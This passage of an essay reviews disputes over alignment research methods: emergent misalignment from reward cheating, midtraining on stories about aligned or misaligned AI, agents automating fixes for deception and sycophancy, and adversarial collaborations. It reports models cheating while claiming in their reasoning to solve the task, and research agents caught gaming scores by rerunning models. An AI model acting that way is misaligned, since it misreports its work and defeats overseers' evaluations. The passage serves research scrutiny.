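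A side experiment provides the best evidence that the open models might explain the small effect from cheating. The team trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, which earlier researchers had found to cause emergent misalignment, and the average rose by only about 4 points. This works as a rough positive control. If a known cause has such a small effect in this model, a small effect from cheating is weak evidence against Anthropic's result.

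The KL penalty may matter too. With a stronger penalty, the models tended to cheat while claiming in their written reasoning to be solving the problem, and they showed less misalignment elsewhere. The team based this on a few runs and treats it as a hypothesis, but two laboratories could easily choose different penalties without noticing.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

A second dispute from 2026 concerns how training on text about AI affects models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. They found that more text about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, while more text about aligned AI made them less so. If this also holds for large commercial models, developers could make them more aligned by adding documents about well-behaved AI to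 the training data.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tried to find out, using the same team's documents. It started with a model the size of its reasoning model o4-mini that had finished pretraining, the first stage of learning from text. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which an AI makes the aligned choice and another on 230,000 in which an AI makes the misaligned one. A third copy skipped this step, called midtraining. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

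On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, where aligned models chose the better answer about 75% of the time and misaligned models about 60%. On five of the seven chat tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects. On one of the other two, the model trained on bad documents behaved better. On tests where the models acted as agents, their averages did not differ significantly.

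A defender of the original claim can point to several differences:

- Tice and colleagues changed what models read during pretraining, while OpenAI added the documents afterwards. Earlier exposure might have a more lasting effect.
- The documents came to about 340 million tokens, which OpenAI says may be too few.
- OpenAI's models scored much higher than the earlier ones on the multiple-choice questions, which left less room for the documents to make a difference.
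- OpenAI left out safety training. The documents might mainly affect what a model learns from that later stage.

OpenAI raised most of these possibilities itself and called the results preliminary. The point about safety training matters more now that Anthropic has proposed model spec midtraining, a method that relies on such training. Developers first train a model on documents that discuss the written principles it should follow, then fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. The documents are supposed to help the model generalize correctly from the examples. OpenAI's experiment had no such examples, so its result isn't evidence against this version.

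The difference in scale is a weaker defence. OpenAI set out to test whether the effect lasts through the training of a large reasoning model, and a developer who wants to use the method needs it to last. The difference in scale can explain the two teams' different results, but it doesn't make the method useful.

One of the dataset's creators replied publicly and accepted much of this. He pointed out that the effect on familiar questions had lasted through heavy reinforcement learning, that the model's abilities hadn't suffered, and that alignment had improved on some of the agent tests closest to the documents. His team had made the documents in about three days to answer a narrow question, and he was confident that better ones would work better with agents. He conceded that good and bad documents had mostly led to the same improvement. He took this to suggest that the documents make ideas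 about alignment more prominent in the model, rather than giving it a good or bad character.

That concession changes the claim, because if good and bad documents help equally, then the original worry, that stories about bad AI make a model bad, did not hold for this model. OpenAI's experiment doesn't test the new explanation, because the third model had no extra documents. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens about something unrelated would show whether the subject of the documents matters.

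### A hundred and fifty attempts against one

Any of these repairs would take researchers' time as well as computing power, but AI agents are starting to do this kind of work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which agents looked for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a training method, running it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and checking the score. They produced 1,601 methods in total.

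An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960, not counting the GPUs. The human researchers in the study received $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day. At these prices, a critic or defender can often spend a weekend testing the claim that a method "needs more tuning". This applies only to methods that train quickly on small models. Agents don't make it cheaper to pretrain a large model on different documents.

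Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in AI safety. The researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This baseline is open to the same complaint that critics make about untuned older methods. The researchers spent up to eight hours per idea writing a proposal. The team then implemented each proposal and trained it with three seeds, but the researcher who wrote it never saw a score or had a chance to revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so their expected best score would be higher even if both sides had equally good ideas.

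The scoring rule made a lack of tuning especially costly. For each of the three to five benchmarks, the team calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Suppose an idea closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks but makes the third slightly worse, so it scores 0. If a small change to the learning rate then closes 2% of the gap on the third, the score rises to about 0.15. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero. On three of the seven problems, every human idea scored zero for at least one of these reasons. Inventors might have fixed some of those ideas if they had seen one result.

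Anthropic's team acknowledges most of this. It treats the result "less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labor", in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. It also says that taking the best of 150 noisy scores biases the agents' figure upwards, and that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better. In the opening summary, however, the team writes that the human researchers had up to eight hours to "develop methods", which underperformed, and leaves out that they could not iterate.

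Another experiment in the study gave the human ideas a fairer test. The team started 30 new runs from the researchers' proposals and told the agents to implement each one faithfully, then improve it. These runs reached scores similar to those of 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. This suggests that a lack of further trials held the human proposals back more than the quality of the ideas did. The result isn't conclusive, because the agents could abandon a proposal after a fair try, and in a related test on jailbreaks they soon converged on similar methods wherever they had started.

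Being able to run many trials cheaply also makes it easier to get a good score by luck. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these they had rerun the same model to get a better score. A researcher defending a method who tries seed after seed is doing the same thing, perhaps without meaning to.

More search doesn't always improve the behaviour that people care about, either. The team tested four deception methods from across the ranking in simulated conversations, where a lower score is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, the top-ranked method 5.7, and a method near the middle of the ranking 5.4. The team warns that four methods are too few to establish a pattern. Still, if a method gains nothing in such conversations after 75 attempts, its defender has a weak case for asking for more.

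### Agreements made before the results

Opponents can avoid some of these arguments by designing the experiment together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. In a dispute between SAE probes and linear probes, SAE supporters would choose and tune the SAE, including its layer and number of active latents, and the critics would tune the linear probe. Neither side could then blame the other for tuning its method poorly. Both sides would get the same budget, and a third party would keep the test tasks hidden.

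They would also write down which result would end the dispute. Suppose the claim is that SAE probes are better when there are only 20 labelled examples, and the third party holds 40 new tasks. The two sides could agree that the SAE probe must win on at least 26. If the methods were equally good and the tasks independent, it would win that many by luck about 4% of the time. If its true win rate were 75%, it would reach 26 about 95% of the time. If it won 25 or fewer, its supporters would withdraw that claim, though they could still defend SAEs for other purposes.

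Hiding one test set may not be enough if both sides know which benchmark it comes from. Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. The third party should therefore draw the tasks from several sources.

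Other sciences have used parts of this arrangement. For *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, replicators asked the original authors for materials and advice, and the journal *eLife* reviewed the protocols and planned analyses before anyone saw a result. The work was slow and difficult, and the replicators completed only 50 of the 193 experiments they selected. The journal *Experimental Economics* has also tried reviewing designs before researchers collect data. Fischbacher and Wolff (2023), in *Symposium “Pre-results review”*, argue that this addresses publication bias, which they consider the central problem. *Many Labs 5* used the same kind of review and fixed its main analyses in advance. In both replication projects, the original authors advised or reviewed, but this did not commit them to accept a failure.

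Chen and colleagues' study also has some of these features. Every method got the same training time, the agents never saw the final benchmark, and each agent had to describe its method in a document it could not change after seeing the score. But the study had no opponent with the same chance to tune. The published accounts of the disputes over SAEs, debate and RLHF don't describe any case where both sides agreed to tune their own methods and name a deciding result beforehand.

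Such an agreement would be easiest to reach for SAE probes, because the models and many of the SAEs are public. It would be harder for emergent misalignment, because Anthropic would have to train its own models, or give outsiders access to them, while someone else chose the tests and the judge. The two sides would also have to decide in advance whether a large effect on one test out of four counts as a success.
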